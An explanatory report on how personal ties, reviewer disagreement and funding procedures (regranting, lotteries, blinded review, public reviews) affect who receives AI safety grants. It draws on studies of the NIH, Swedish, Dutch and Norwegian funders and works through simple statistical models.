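Both the fair funder and the biased one mostly fund people they know, but they need different remedies. The fair funder should find out more about strangers. If it instead ignored what it knows about acquaintances, the two groups would have equal success rates, but it would miss good projects that it now finds. The biased funder needs a different rule or a different decision-maker.

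### Comparing the weakest funded projects

Economists separate the two explanations with an outcome test, which they usually credit to Gary Becker, who applied it to discrimination in lending. The test compares friends' projects that only just qualified for funding with other applicants' projects that only just qualified. The two sets should turn out equally well on average if everyone faced the same standard, and the friends' projects should do worse if friends faced a lower one.

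| | Share funded | Average quality of funded projects | Expected quality at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 2.3% | 1.19 | 1.0 |
| Known applicants, same bar | 10.6% | 1.38 | 1.0 |
| Known applicants, lower bar | 15.9% | 1.22 | 0.8 |

Averages over all the funded projects are misleading. Under the fair funder, known applicants average 1.38 and strangers 1.19, so strangers seem to have had an easier time getting funded. Under the biased funder, known applicants still average slightly more than strangers. Good results from the applicants a funder knows therefore don't show that it treated everyone alike.

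In this test, the weakest projects are those the funder rated lowest before paying, not those that turned out worst. Results from strangers' projects vary more around the funder's estimates, so the worst failures may well be strangers' projects even when the funder applies the same standard to everyone. Anyone running the test therefore needs the funder's scores from the time of the decision.

The test also needs a lot of grants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bar that is 0.2 lower for friends, researchers would need about 220 borderline grants in each group, even if they could measure quality perfectly. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in total, including those that were not borderline. Dense ties make the problem worse because they leave too few strangers to compare friends with. If a fair funder knows 450 of its 500 applicants, it will back about 48 of them and one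 stranger.

### How much reviewers agree

If experts disagree about the same proposal, an applicant's chances depend on who reads it. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments, or on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved.

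Agreement between reviewers was hard to detect because the NIH had funded all of the applications, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Measured agreement can fall to zero in such a narrow sample even if reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range of applications, as *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) explains. But agreement was also low when 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had not funded.

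The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and used preregistered methods to analyse the 89,284 that met its criteria. Differences between applications explained only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. Reviewers' general harshness or leniency had little to do with how much they disagreed, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would not reduce disagreement much.

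Hesselberg and colleagues found that experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement. The researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice different things in a proposal or belong to rival schools of thought. Specialists in AI safety could easily disagree more than the Norwegian ones did, because experts in that field disagree on basic assumptions.

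Adding reviewers makes the average score more reliable. If $r$ is the share of the variation in one reviewer's scores that comes from real differences between applications, the share for the average of $k$ independent reviewers is

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.25$, one reviewer knows as much about a project as the model's funder knows about a stranger's project. Five reviewers together reach 0.63 and six reach 0.67, so asking five or six people about a stranger's project would be about as good as knowing the applicant. This could help funders reach outsiders, but it would take time that AI safety grantmakers say they lack. The calculation also assumes that reviewers agree because they recognise quality. If they agree because they share a prejudice, adding reviewers will only make the funder more confident in that prejudice.

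Low agreement between reviewers leads to the largest share of wrong choices when few applicants are funded. To illustrate its method, *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) converts published agreement figures into error rates. In the worst case, with two reviewers, very low agreement and funding for 5% of applicants, about 75% of the winners did not belong among the best 5%. In one of the best cases, with more than four reviewers, better agreement and funding for 51% of applicants, 18% of the winners did not belong among the best 51%. The 2026 grantmaking.ai round funded 5.7% of its applicants. If its reviewers agreed no more than those in the worst case, most of its winners would not have been among the strongest 5.7%, though they may still have been well above average.

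Reviewers seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved money 81% to 82% of the time for the poorer applications and 33% to 35% of the time for the top ones. Part of this gap would arise by chance. If two reviewers each approved a random quarter of the applications, the second would agree with 75% of the first one's rejections and 25% of the first one's approvals. Still, a grantmaker can probably trust a quick first screening more than a detailed ranking of the finalists.

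Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 0.8 or more counts as reliable. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, so each panel had reached its own consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators also discuss projects and revise their scores, so their agreement at the end of a round is weak evidence that a second group would have chosen the same projects. A funder could test this by giving some applications to two groups that do not talk to each other.

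### Expertise and bias together

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tested whether reviewers who know an applicant's field bring useful information or favour their own kind of work. She used about 100,000 NIH applications and treated a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's research. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants who had the same number of connected reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them.

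Li found that reviewers were better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area, but were also biased in favour of those projects. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a rule that kept connected reviewers away could have made the choices worse. Li also used related publications to estimate the quality of applications that the NIH refused, which most studies of grants cannot do.

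This is the best evidence for letting AI safety grantmakers judge people in their own circle, but it covers only some of the conditions they work under. Citing someone's paper is a much weaker tie than sharing a house or an employer with them. An NIH reviewer also shares the decision with a committee, while a regrantor can decide alone. Personal ties could therefore bias decisions more in AI safety, but they could also provide more information, since a grantmaker who has supervised someone for months knows things that aren't in any publication list.

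Closeness to a subject can make reviewers harsher. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 experts to 150 medical research proposals at a university, producing 2,130 expert-proposal pairs. Experts gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they noticed more flaws. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

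Li's result and this one are compatible, because the experts in the randomised study did not know who had written the proposals, while Li's reviewers did and had cited the applicants' work. An AI safety grantmaker might similarly be hard on an anonymous proposal in their own speciality and generous to a friend who works in it. The penalty for novelty matters more in AI safety than in most of medicine, because hits-based giving depends on finding unusual projects. But a field without settled standards may also attract more proposals that are original and wrong.

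### Ties to members of a Swedish committee

The best-known study of personal ties in grantmaking is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997). Wennerås and Wold went to court to obtain the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for 114 people who had applied for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. They compared each applicant's competence score, on a scale from 0 to 4, with several measures of the applicant's publications and citations.

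Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex and productivity without one. The council multiplied three scores together, so this advantage alone raised an average applicant's final score by about 9%. To match it through publications, an applicant without ties needed 67 more "impact points", which Wennerås and Wold calculated from the standing of the journals. The average applicant had only 40. The council's rules barred members from scoring applicants they had ties to, so the higher scores came from their colleagues.

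Better information could explain some of the higher scores for applicants with ties, because they had also published more on average and may have been better in ways that a publication list does not show. But information alone should help some applicants and hurt others. In the model, knowing applicants spreads the funder's estimates further apart without raising their average. A higher average score for applicants with ties therefore means either that they were better or that reviewers favoured them.

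The evidence is also thin, since only about 14 of the 114 applicants had a tie and the uncertainty range for the 67 points runs from 29 to 105. Scholars have since disputed the study's other famous result, that women needed to be about two and a half times as productive as men to get the same score. Sandström's *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?* reproduced the calculations but found that the gap between men and women largely disappeared after adjusting for differences between committees and fields. His 2024 data release, *Reproducibility*, also lists errors in the original dataset and reports a disadvantage for men after adjustment.

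The estimate for ties came from the same regressions, so it could have the same problems. But unlike the result for women, the effect of ties appeared again in later applications to the Swedish council. *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) examined those applications and adjusted for differences between committees and fields. Women received slightly higher scores than comparable men, while applicants of either sex with a tie to a reviewer received a bonus of about 15%.

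In a reply in the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen, the Swedish Research Council pointed out that ties and scores can rise together without nepotism, and that only further study could establish the cause. It also rejected Hällsten and Sandström's proposal that people who are not researchers should lead the assessment, arguing that respected scientists should judge science. An AI safety funder could answer its critics the same way, and the answer would be equally hard to refute without data on how the projects turned out.

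Agreement among reviewers would not show that they were unbiased. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used language models to score 142 applications to the same Swedish council from 1994, with personal details removed. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores. This was 56% of the correlation between reviewers, so the reviewers' correlation must have been about 0.59. The paper reports that 0.2 to 0.4 is common at major funders. The reviewers therefore agreed unusually well in a system where personal ties seem to have mattered, and a shared preference for colleagues' protégés would have made them agree more.

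The Swedish results suggest that recusal, where people with a conflict withdraw from a decision, may not prevent favouritism in AI safety funding. The other members of a small panel will often know whose friend the applicant is. However, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that his own recusal at the Survival and Flourishing Fund cost an applicant money, which suggests an effect in the opposite direction. The fund's rules may explain this, since conflicted evaluators there cannot give the applicant any of the money they control, while conflicted Swedish panel members only withheld a score.

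### How early winners pull ahead

A small advantage at the start of a career can grow, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured it in a Dutch programme that gives researchers €250,000 soon after their PhD. The programme ranks applicants and funds everyone above a line, so the study could compare applicants just above the line with those just below it, whose proposals were almost as good.

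| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more from later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. They had not published more or attracted more citations. Part of the gap came from losers who stopped applying. If both groups had been equally successful per application, the winners' higher application rate would have raised their overall success rate from 10% to about 15%. The winners' applications also did better, either because the first grant impressed reviewers or because it gave the winners time to write a stronger second proposal.

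The Dutch effect appears unusually large. Across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers later won another grant, a gap that could be due to chance. Among all applicants, earlier winners were more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not give them higher scores. Discouragement is therefore a better-supported explanation than reviewer bias.

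Discouragement could easily be stronger in AI safety. A Dutch scientist who is refused a grant usually still has a university career, while an independent researcher who is refused may have to leave the field to earn a living. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which takes almost no effort. Funders that do not answer most proposals leave those applicants unable to tell a near miss from a hopeless case.

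The lack of any effect on publications might also apply to AI safety, but this is less certain because the unsuccessful Dutch applicants could often continue their research with other money. In AI safety, a first grant may decide whether a project happens at all. If so, winners would actually achieve more, and a later funder would be right to consider their results. An outsider who saw only a string of successful applications could not tell whether the success was deserved or came from an advantage that began with luck.

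### Race and the information gap

*Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards* (Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues, 2011) compared success rates by race across more than 80,000 NIH applications. Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win a grant. After controlling for education, training, earlier awards, publications and employer, the gap was still 10 points. Applications with equally strong scores were equally likely to be funded regardless of the applicant's race, so the gap arose during or before reviewers' scoring.

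The information model is one possible explanation besides prejudice. If Black scientists are less likely to know reviewers or to have worked in laboratories that reviewers know well, a reviewer with no racial preference would still fund fewer of them. The gap would still be harmful, because many good projects would go unfunded. Prejudice also remains a possible cause. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare borderline grants, which Ginther and colleagues did not do.

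The gap may then widen over a career. *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* links racial differences in success rates to the Matthew effect, because reviewers rely on past achievements, which past grants help to produce. For the same reason, Ginther and colleagues' adjustment for earlier awards and publications would hide the effect of any earlier discrimination that left applicants with fewer awards.

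The size of the American gap can't be applied directly to AI safety, because the field is young and international and its applicants differ from NIH applicants in age, nationality and career. But the same mechanism operates wherever a funder relies on reputation and some group has less access to the circles in which reputations form. AI safety funders plainly rely on reputation. The published grant lists omit applicants' race, so they don't show how large any resulting gap is.

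### Bias in individual decisions and in who is found

Reviewer bias can be common without affecting most decisions. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions. In the other cases, the project was good or bad enough that a moderately biased score made no difference. Many applicants compete for some of the money in AI safety, so more projects there may fall between these extremes, where bias can change the decision. But if funders learn of few projects, bias in who comes to their attention will matter more.

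Donors to science often fund organisations in their own state. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) uses the tax forms of American nonprofits from 2010 to 2019 to trace nearly a million grants, worth $208bn, to organisations involved in science and higher education. Recipients in the donor's own state received 35% of the grants and 49% of the money. If location made no difference, they would have received about 5% of the grants.

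Many donors want to support their local university, so giving locally is not necessarily a mistake. Shekhtman and colleagues also looked at 27 large foundations with a stated mission to advance science. These often advertise nationally, but they gave on average 30% of their money in their home state. The Gates Foundation gave science institutions in Washington State ten times what a random allocation would have given them. Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that closer professional and social ties may be the cause, but their data don't measure whether the local projects were better or worse.

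The relationships also last. Of the donors who supported a recipient in one year, 69% did so again the next year, and after seven years the figure was nearly 90%. The typical amount hardly changed over time. Two donors who shared one recipient were also 135 times as likely as two random donors to share another. The second donor may be following the first or may have reached the same conclusion independently, and the grants look identical in both cases.

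Long relationships and shared recipients are visible in AI safety funding, but comparing grants by the distance between funder and recipient would be harder. Much of the field works in a few places, such as the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so a funder there would make many local grants even if it ignored location. Many of the field's social ties also form through online forums and training programmes. Someone in Nairobi who has been through the right programme may have closer ties to a grantmaker than an academic who works a few streets away. A useful study would record who had worked or trained together and compare where grants go with where qualified people live.

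Venture capitalists also fund people with little track record and rely on introductions. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. About 30% of their deals came through professional contacts, another 20% from other investors and 8% from companies they had already backed. The venture capitalists found nearly 30% themselves, and only about 10% came from founders who approached them without an introduction.

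These figures do not show that referrals lead to good investments. The founders who wrote in cold may have been weaker, or investors may have looked at their messages less carefully. Coefficient's scouts and referral bounties look much like venture capitalists' methods, but venture capitalists eventually find out which investments made money, so they have a reason to stop listening to friends whose recommendations keep losing money. A grantmaker may never be sure whether a research group that a friend recommended was disappointing.

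### Why refused applicants matter

A funder cannot learn its error rate by looking only at the projects it supported. Suppose it funds 20 of 100 applicants and 12 of the 20 succeed. If 60% of the 80 refused applicants would also have succeeded with the same money, the funder did no better than it would have by choosing at random, but if only 10% would have, it did much better.

A funder could, at least in principle, review its grants and count the bad ones, but the review would not show the good projects it missed. Missing a good project is the error a funder is most likely to make with strangers. In the model, the funder misses 92% of strangers with excellent projects and 53% of known applicants with equally good ones.

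Looking only at grantees also makes a funder's scores seem less useful than they are. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 successful applications out of 2,063 to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, a success rate of 11%. If reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later results among all applicants, and only the top-scoring 11% were funded, the correlation among grantees would be about 0.23. The weak link between NIH scores and grantees' later productivity is therefore a better argument against trusting small score differences between good proposals than against using scores to reject bad ones.

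Li's study and the Dutch one show that it is possible to track refused applicants. An AI safety funder could check after three years whether a refused project went ahead and ask specialists to rate what it produced. To learn how projects that never happened for lack of money would have turned out, the funder would have to fund some that it would normally refuse, choosing them by lottery to make the comparison fair.

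### What funders have published about their own record

Coefficient's staff often attach forecasts to a grant, such as the probability that a grantee will reach a certain goal by a certain date. In 2022 Coefficient published an unusual check on its grantmakers' judgement, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, in which Javier Prieto compared 743 of these forecasts with what happened. Overall the grantmakers' probabilities were about right, and they did somewhat better than someone who answered 50% every time. They were too optimistic when they were most confident, since events they gave at least a 90% chance happened less often than that.

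The forecasts covered all of the organisation's causes, so they show only indirectly how well its AI safety staff judge projects. They were also about grants it had decided to make. A grantmaker can correctly predict that a group will hire five researchers without knowing whether their work will reduce any danger, or whether a group it rejected would have done more.

Nuño Sempere, an outside researcher, reviewed another funder's early grants in *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Of the 23 grants he rated, he judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better, and he found very little information about roughly a quarter. This is a creditable result for a fund that backed many individuals with little track record. But he based the expectations on his own reading of what each grant was for, and he didn't rate refused applicants in the same way. The former chair's later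 view that the fund had done good is informed, but it also lacks a comparison with refused applicants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reviews past grants when it resets its speculators' budgets. But the evaluators often belong to the same circle as the speculators and may judge a project before its results are clear. A speculator who backs a popular friend could therefore be rated well even if the project achieves nothing.

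Coefficient could learn more from forecasts like those Prieto analysed if grantmakers also recorded whether they already knew the applicant. Useful personal knowledge would make forecasts about acquaintances more accurate, while unconscious favouritism would make them more overoptimistic than forecasts about strangers. Both effects could occur at once, as Li found at the NIH. The comparison would still cover only grantees, but it would not require making new grants or disclosing the names of refused applicants.

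## Whether other ways of allocating money do better

Critics of AI safety grantmaking have proposed many changes, each of which addresses a particular problem. For example, a lottery doesn't help people who never heard about the funding, and a donor who owns AI shares still has a conflict of interest when applicants' names are hidden. Most of the evidence on how well these changes work comes from science funding, because the schemes within AI safety are small or new.

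| Change | Fault it is meant to correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets for regrantors | A few busy people miss small projects | Nobody checks each grant closely |
| Rounds where one champion is enough | Committees reject unusual work | Overrated projects get through |
| Public reviews | Only insiders know who is good | Less privacy and less candour |
| Partial lotteries | Panels rank near-equal proposals by chance or taste | Some weaker winners |
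| Hidden names | Reviewers favour friends and famous people | Reviewers lose the track record |
| More independent funders | One funder's views shape the field | Duplicated work and more chances to fund something harmful |
| Many small grants | Too much rides on a few organisations | Too little money to run a team |

### Budgets for more people

The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on the largest scale. In 2022 it gave budgets to more than 100 people, who could recommend grants across all its causes. They often backed individuals and young projects. Most of these grants were less than a year old when FTX collapsed, so there was little time to compare them with the grants the fund's own staff made.

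Manifund's programme has lasted longer but moves much less money. Its regrantors' median grant is $6,500, so they reach projects too small for Coefficient to investigate. The usual criticism is that regrantors come from the same circles as the grantmakers they are meant to supplement. Manifund's list supports this, since it includes employees of AI companies and of well-known safety nonprofits.

When regrantors know many of the same people, the benefit of adding more regrantors shrinks quickly. Suppose each regrantor knows 100 people who might do good work. Ten regrantors with no contacts in common would reach 1,000 people. If each instead knows a random 100 people from the same community of 300, the first five would reach about 260 of them and all ten about 295. An eleventh from that community would add fewer than two new people on average, while one from outside it could add 100. A funder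 that wants regranting to correct a bias in who gets found should therefore ask prospective regrantors who they know that its current regrantors don't.

### Rounds that need one champion

Lightcone Infrastructure ran an earlier scheme, Lightspeed Grants, in 2023 with Jaan Tallinn as its main funder. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* described an application form that would take one to two hours. About five evaluators would judge the applications, chosen for their general reasoning ability and for having applicants and referees in their networks. Lightspeed recommended $9.62m (45%) of the $21.29m in a 2023 round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced, so the short form did not limit the scheme to tiny grants.

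The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was to give away $20m to $40m, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Shapira was one of six evaluators in the main track, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each. *Open Thread 428*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the fund was also trying out tracks on animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. These may bring in applicants from new circles, but mostly for work outside AI safety. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, so if the fund takes its usual six to eight months, the round will finish between late October and late December.

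Only some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators change from year to year. Three of the six it named in 2024 returned in 2025. One of the six, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and runs his own grants programme, was evaluating again in 2026. Returning evaluators already know many applicants, which saves time, but a project that none of them liked one year faces some of the same people the next.

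Lightcone Commons, the newer platform, announced on its website that it had decided its first round's grants by mid-November 2026. The list of winners isn't enough to tell whether the round reached new people. Many of the applications came from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a recipient could be new to Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz and still be well known in the field. A fair count would distinguish people with no earlier safety grant, people who had received a small one, and people the big funders already supported.

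Most of the money for the round was also due to come from two men whose money already supports much of the field. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), written before the round, says that Tallinn offered $10m on condition that others gave as much, and that Moskovitz planned to give about $5m. About $2m each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund would bring the matching money to $9m, leaving $1m for smaller donors to give. If a single donor gave that $1m, the round would have an effective number of funders of about 3.0, making it less concentrated than the field as a whole, which had 1.8 in 2025.

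Some of the platform's rules should help newcomers. Habryka gives no special treatment to matching pledges, which favour established groups. Applicants must fill in only four sections, which they can edit later. Other rules help evaluators who are already well known. A new evaluator can expect to spend 40 to 50 hours preparing and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. If funders send $250,000 through an evaluator, that evaluator would earn $5,000 in fees, or roughly $60 to $80 an hour for the first round. An evaluator no funder has heard of might earn nothing. A person with unusual contacts but no reputation therefore takes the biggest risk by joining.

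### Public reviews and the cost of applying

The website grantmaking.ai publishes funding opportunities and lets people post evaluations of them. Its 2026 round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to *Open Thread 441*. Public reviews could help applicants without connections, because every donor can see a good review from a stranger. They could also discourage honest criticism. Few people want to write under their own name that a colleague's project is weak, and reviewers often can't publish the most serious concerns, such as suspected fraud.

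The round's totals suggest that there was too little money to fund every project reviewers approved. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 33 received money. If every funded project was among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding all 91 at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost $2.8m instead of $1m. By contrast, Favaloro found few excellent technical projects ready for funding at Open Philanthropy. But an endorsement for a $30,000 grant is a much lower standard than "excellent", and neither claim shows how the unfunded projects would have gone.

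ACX Grants, Alexander's programme, also had more promising applications than it funded. In 2025 it funded 42 of 654 applications across many subjects, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) told the rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas. It attributed some rejections to evaluators being unable to examine the ideas deeply enough, some to complicated conflicts of interest and some to a lack of money. The first two reasons are not evidence that the projects were weak, and applicants from unfamiliar fields would be especially likely to be rejected for the first reason.

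Open calls also take up applicants' time. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Since a year has fewer than 300 working days, the applications take more research time than the fellowship funds. If grantmaking.ai's 581 applicants spent two hours each, they spent about seven months of full-time work in total competing for $1m. That is a tolerable amount of time, but a week each would not have been.

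Asking for a short proposal first reduces this waste. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, and AISI invited full applications for 101 of them and funded 60. If a first proposal took one day and a full one took ten, applicants spent about 1,800 days in total, compared with 8,000 if everyone had written a full proposal.

Bak-Coleman mainly criticises Moonshots, a new American scheme to which the National Science Foundation is contributing $17.25m. It will give eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their ideas before they compete for a $10m round. A venture capitalist founded the institute that runs the scheme, and Bak-Coleman thinks the list of permitted topics favours industry. He has long opposed the government's science reforms, so he is not a neutral judge of this one. But a new procedure can leave the old bias in place if the same people choose the topics.

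### Whether funders pick topics better than chance

The better a funder's judgement is, the more the funder loses by relying on it less. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, compared the topics that eight large research funders supported with topics chosen at random. His firm sells lists of emerging topics, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

Gracia used biomedical papers. For June of each year from 2017 to 2022, he took a pool of candidate topics that his firm's software had selected. He counted a topic as growing if the number of papers three years later was at least 100 and at least three times the number in the year before the starting date, and as declining if the number had fallen by 30% or more. He counted a funder as having supported a topic if any of its grants since 2010, of any size, named the topic in the title or description. He then made a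 second comparison using only the topics that each funder's grants named most often, up to twenty a year.

| Funder | Growing, all supported topics | Growing, most-named topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 25.5% | 28.8% |
| National Institutes of Health | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 24.7% | 35.8% |
| European Commission | 27.0% | 35.8% |
| French National Research Agency | 25.2% | 27.4% |
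| National Science Foundation | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| Gates Foundation | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Random choice from the pool | 20.2% | 22.3% |

Most of the funders did slightly better than chance. Among the most-named topics, only the British funder and the European Commission did clearly better, while the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was just outside the range that chance would explain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) did no better than a random draw, but it is so large that its portfolio was likely to resemble the whole pool.

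Funders get no credit in this comparison for avoiding unpromising topics, because the software had already removed most of them. Only 1.4% of all the biomedical topics Gracia tracked grew this much, against about 20% of those in the pool. Gracia also missed grants that described a topic in other words. For example, Wellcome had funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* before scientists renamed it, and an exact search for the new name would not find those grants.

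Judging funders by whether their topics grow can make them look better than they are, because grants pay for papers, and some topics may have grown because of the funding. Growth is also a poor measure of value. COVID-19, for example, counted as a declining topic in one year because the surge of papers had passed.

Gracia's software did much better than any funder, with 70.8% of the topics it chose growing, but he developed it knowing which topics had grown. He can test it properly in 2029 and 2030 by checking predictions whose digital fingerprints he recorded in 2026. The method is secret, and he does not claim that it selects better than funders do.

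Two smaller findings bear on hits-based giving. Topics that Wellcome had first funded at least five years before the starting date grew 18.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% for those it had first funded within two years of it. A funder taking early risks would expect this pattern, although the difference is not far from what chance could produce. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which had bet heavily on single-cell biology, had the highest share of growing topics, but 21.7% of its topics declined, compared with 13.0% of the pool. It had only 46 cases, and many of the declining topics came from its pandemic-era education and community grants. The results don't measure how well AI safety grantmakers choose, but they make it less safe to assume that a large expert staff must choose much better than chance among plausible candidates.

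### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject the weak proposals and may fund a few clear favourites. The funder then draws the remaining winners at random from the proposals that reviewers could not rank against each other. The draw prevents a friendship or a reviewer's mood from deciding close cases, and it saves the time panels spend arguing about small differences.

Science funders have tried both narrow and wide lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation has allowed draws between proposals near the funding cut-off since 2021. It uses reviewers' scores to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and only proposals whose range crosses the cut-off can enter the draw. This rule changes few funding decisions. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany added a draw to a programme for daring research ideas between 2017 and 2020. Its jury chose some winners from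 anonymous proposals, and the foundation drew others from those the jury considered good enough.

The British Academy went furthest in using a lottery. In 2022 it began to choose the winners of its small research grants, worth up to £10,000, at random from all the applications that passed review. It reported more applications and a wider range of winners, including more from ethnic minorities and from institutions that had rarely won before. But it changed the rule for everyone at once, so publicity or other changes in who applied may explain part of this. The results also don't show whether the winners did better or worse research than applicants chosen by a panel would have.

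How much a lottery lowers the quality of funded projects depends mainly on how many proposals enter the draw. Suppose 100 people apply for ten grants, and project quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two reviewers, who agree about as well as the Norwegian ones did, score each proposal, and their scores are averaged. The average explains about 40% of the variance in quality if the reviewers' agreement reflects quality and not a shared prejudice.

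| How the ten winners are chosen | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 1.11 |
| Five highest scores, then five drawn from the next ten | 1.06 |
| Ten drawn from the top thirty | 0.73 |
| Ten drawn from the top fifty | 0.50 |
| Ten drawn from everyone | 0 |

A lottery among the proposals ranked sixth to fifteenth lowers the average quality of funded proposals by only about 4%, and it raises the twelfth-placed applicant's chance of funding from zero to 50%. A lottery among the top half loses more than half the benefit of having reviewers. AI safety funders could therefore use the Swiss version with almost no loss of quality, but it would help few of the people whom reviewers badly underrate, because their proposals never rank near the funding line.

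A lottery might also exclude the projects that hits-based giving is meant to find. If only proposals with a good average score can enter the draw, a project that one expert loves and four dislike won't qualify. The funder could let each evaluator enter one such project regardless of its average score. The larger difficulty for Coefficient is that it usually has no list of applicants to draw from.

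### Hiding names

Blinded review hides applicants' names and employers from the people who score their proposals. The NIH tested this by having reviewers score the same applications with and without identifying details. Hiding the details cut the gap in scores between Black and white applicants by about half, mostly because white applicants scored worse. Some of those applicants had probably benefited from a well-known name or laboratory. The blinded scores weren't necessarily more accurate, though, since a good record can be a sign of good future work.

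In the previous section's model of known and unknown applicants, hiding names makes funding fairer but lowers the average quality of grants. With 500 applicants of each kind and names visible, the funder makes about 64 grants with an average quality of 1.35, and 18% of them go to unknown applicants. If the funder hides the names, knows as little about everyone as it did about unknown applicants, and still makes 64 grants, unknown applicants can expect half of them, but the average quality falls to 0.98.

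That is a large loss, and it would be larger where the track record is the main evidence. Coefficient's Project Tailwind asks founders about their past work because it is paying for their ability to build an organisation, and founders who had to apply anonymously could show little more than a plan. Reviewers who can't see names would also miss that an applicant had faked data in an earlier project. And in a field this small, they would recognise many of the plans anyway.

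A funder can keep most of the information about applicants by hiding names only at first. Reviewers would score the research idea blind and record that score, then see the applicant's track record and score the idea again. Comparing the two scores would at least reveal large changes in favour of acquaintances. The method suits a call for research proposals much better than a search for founders, and it would add little to the cost.

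### New donors and old advisers

New donors add money immediately, but they add an independent judgement only if they or their advisers assess grants themselves. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers. Coefficient alone had about 70 AI safety staff by the middle of the year, so it had either grown quickly or employed many people whom Hazell would not count. If 60 people handled the $1.78bn that Manifund expects the main funders to give in 2026, each would be responsible for about $30m. Donors who want experienced advice will mostly have to rely on these same people.

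Suppose $n$ donors with equal budgets each follow one adviser, and any donor chooses adviser $i$ with probability $p_i$. The effective number of deciders is then roughly

$$N_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If half the donors choose the best-known adviser and the rest are spread evenly over five others, the squares of the advisers' shares sum to 0.30. Ten donors then give about 2.7 effective deciders, a hundred give about 3.3, and even a thousand give no more than 3.33. An eleventh donor who hires a capable person from outside the field could add more variety of judgement than a thousand more donors who consult the same six advisers.

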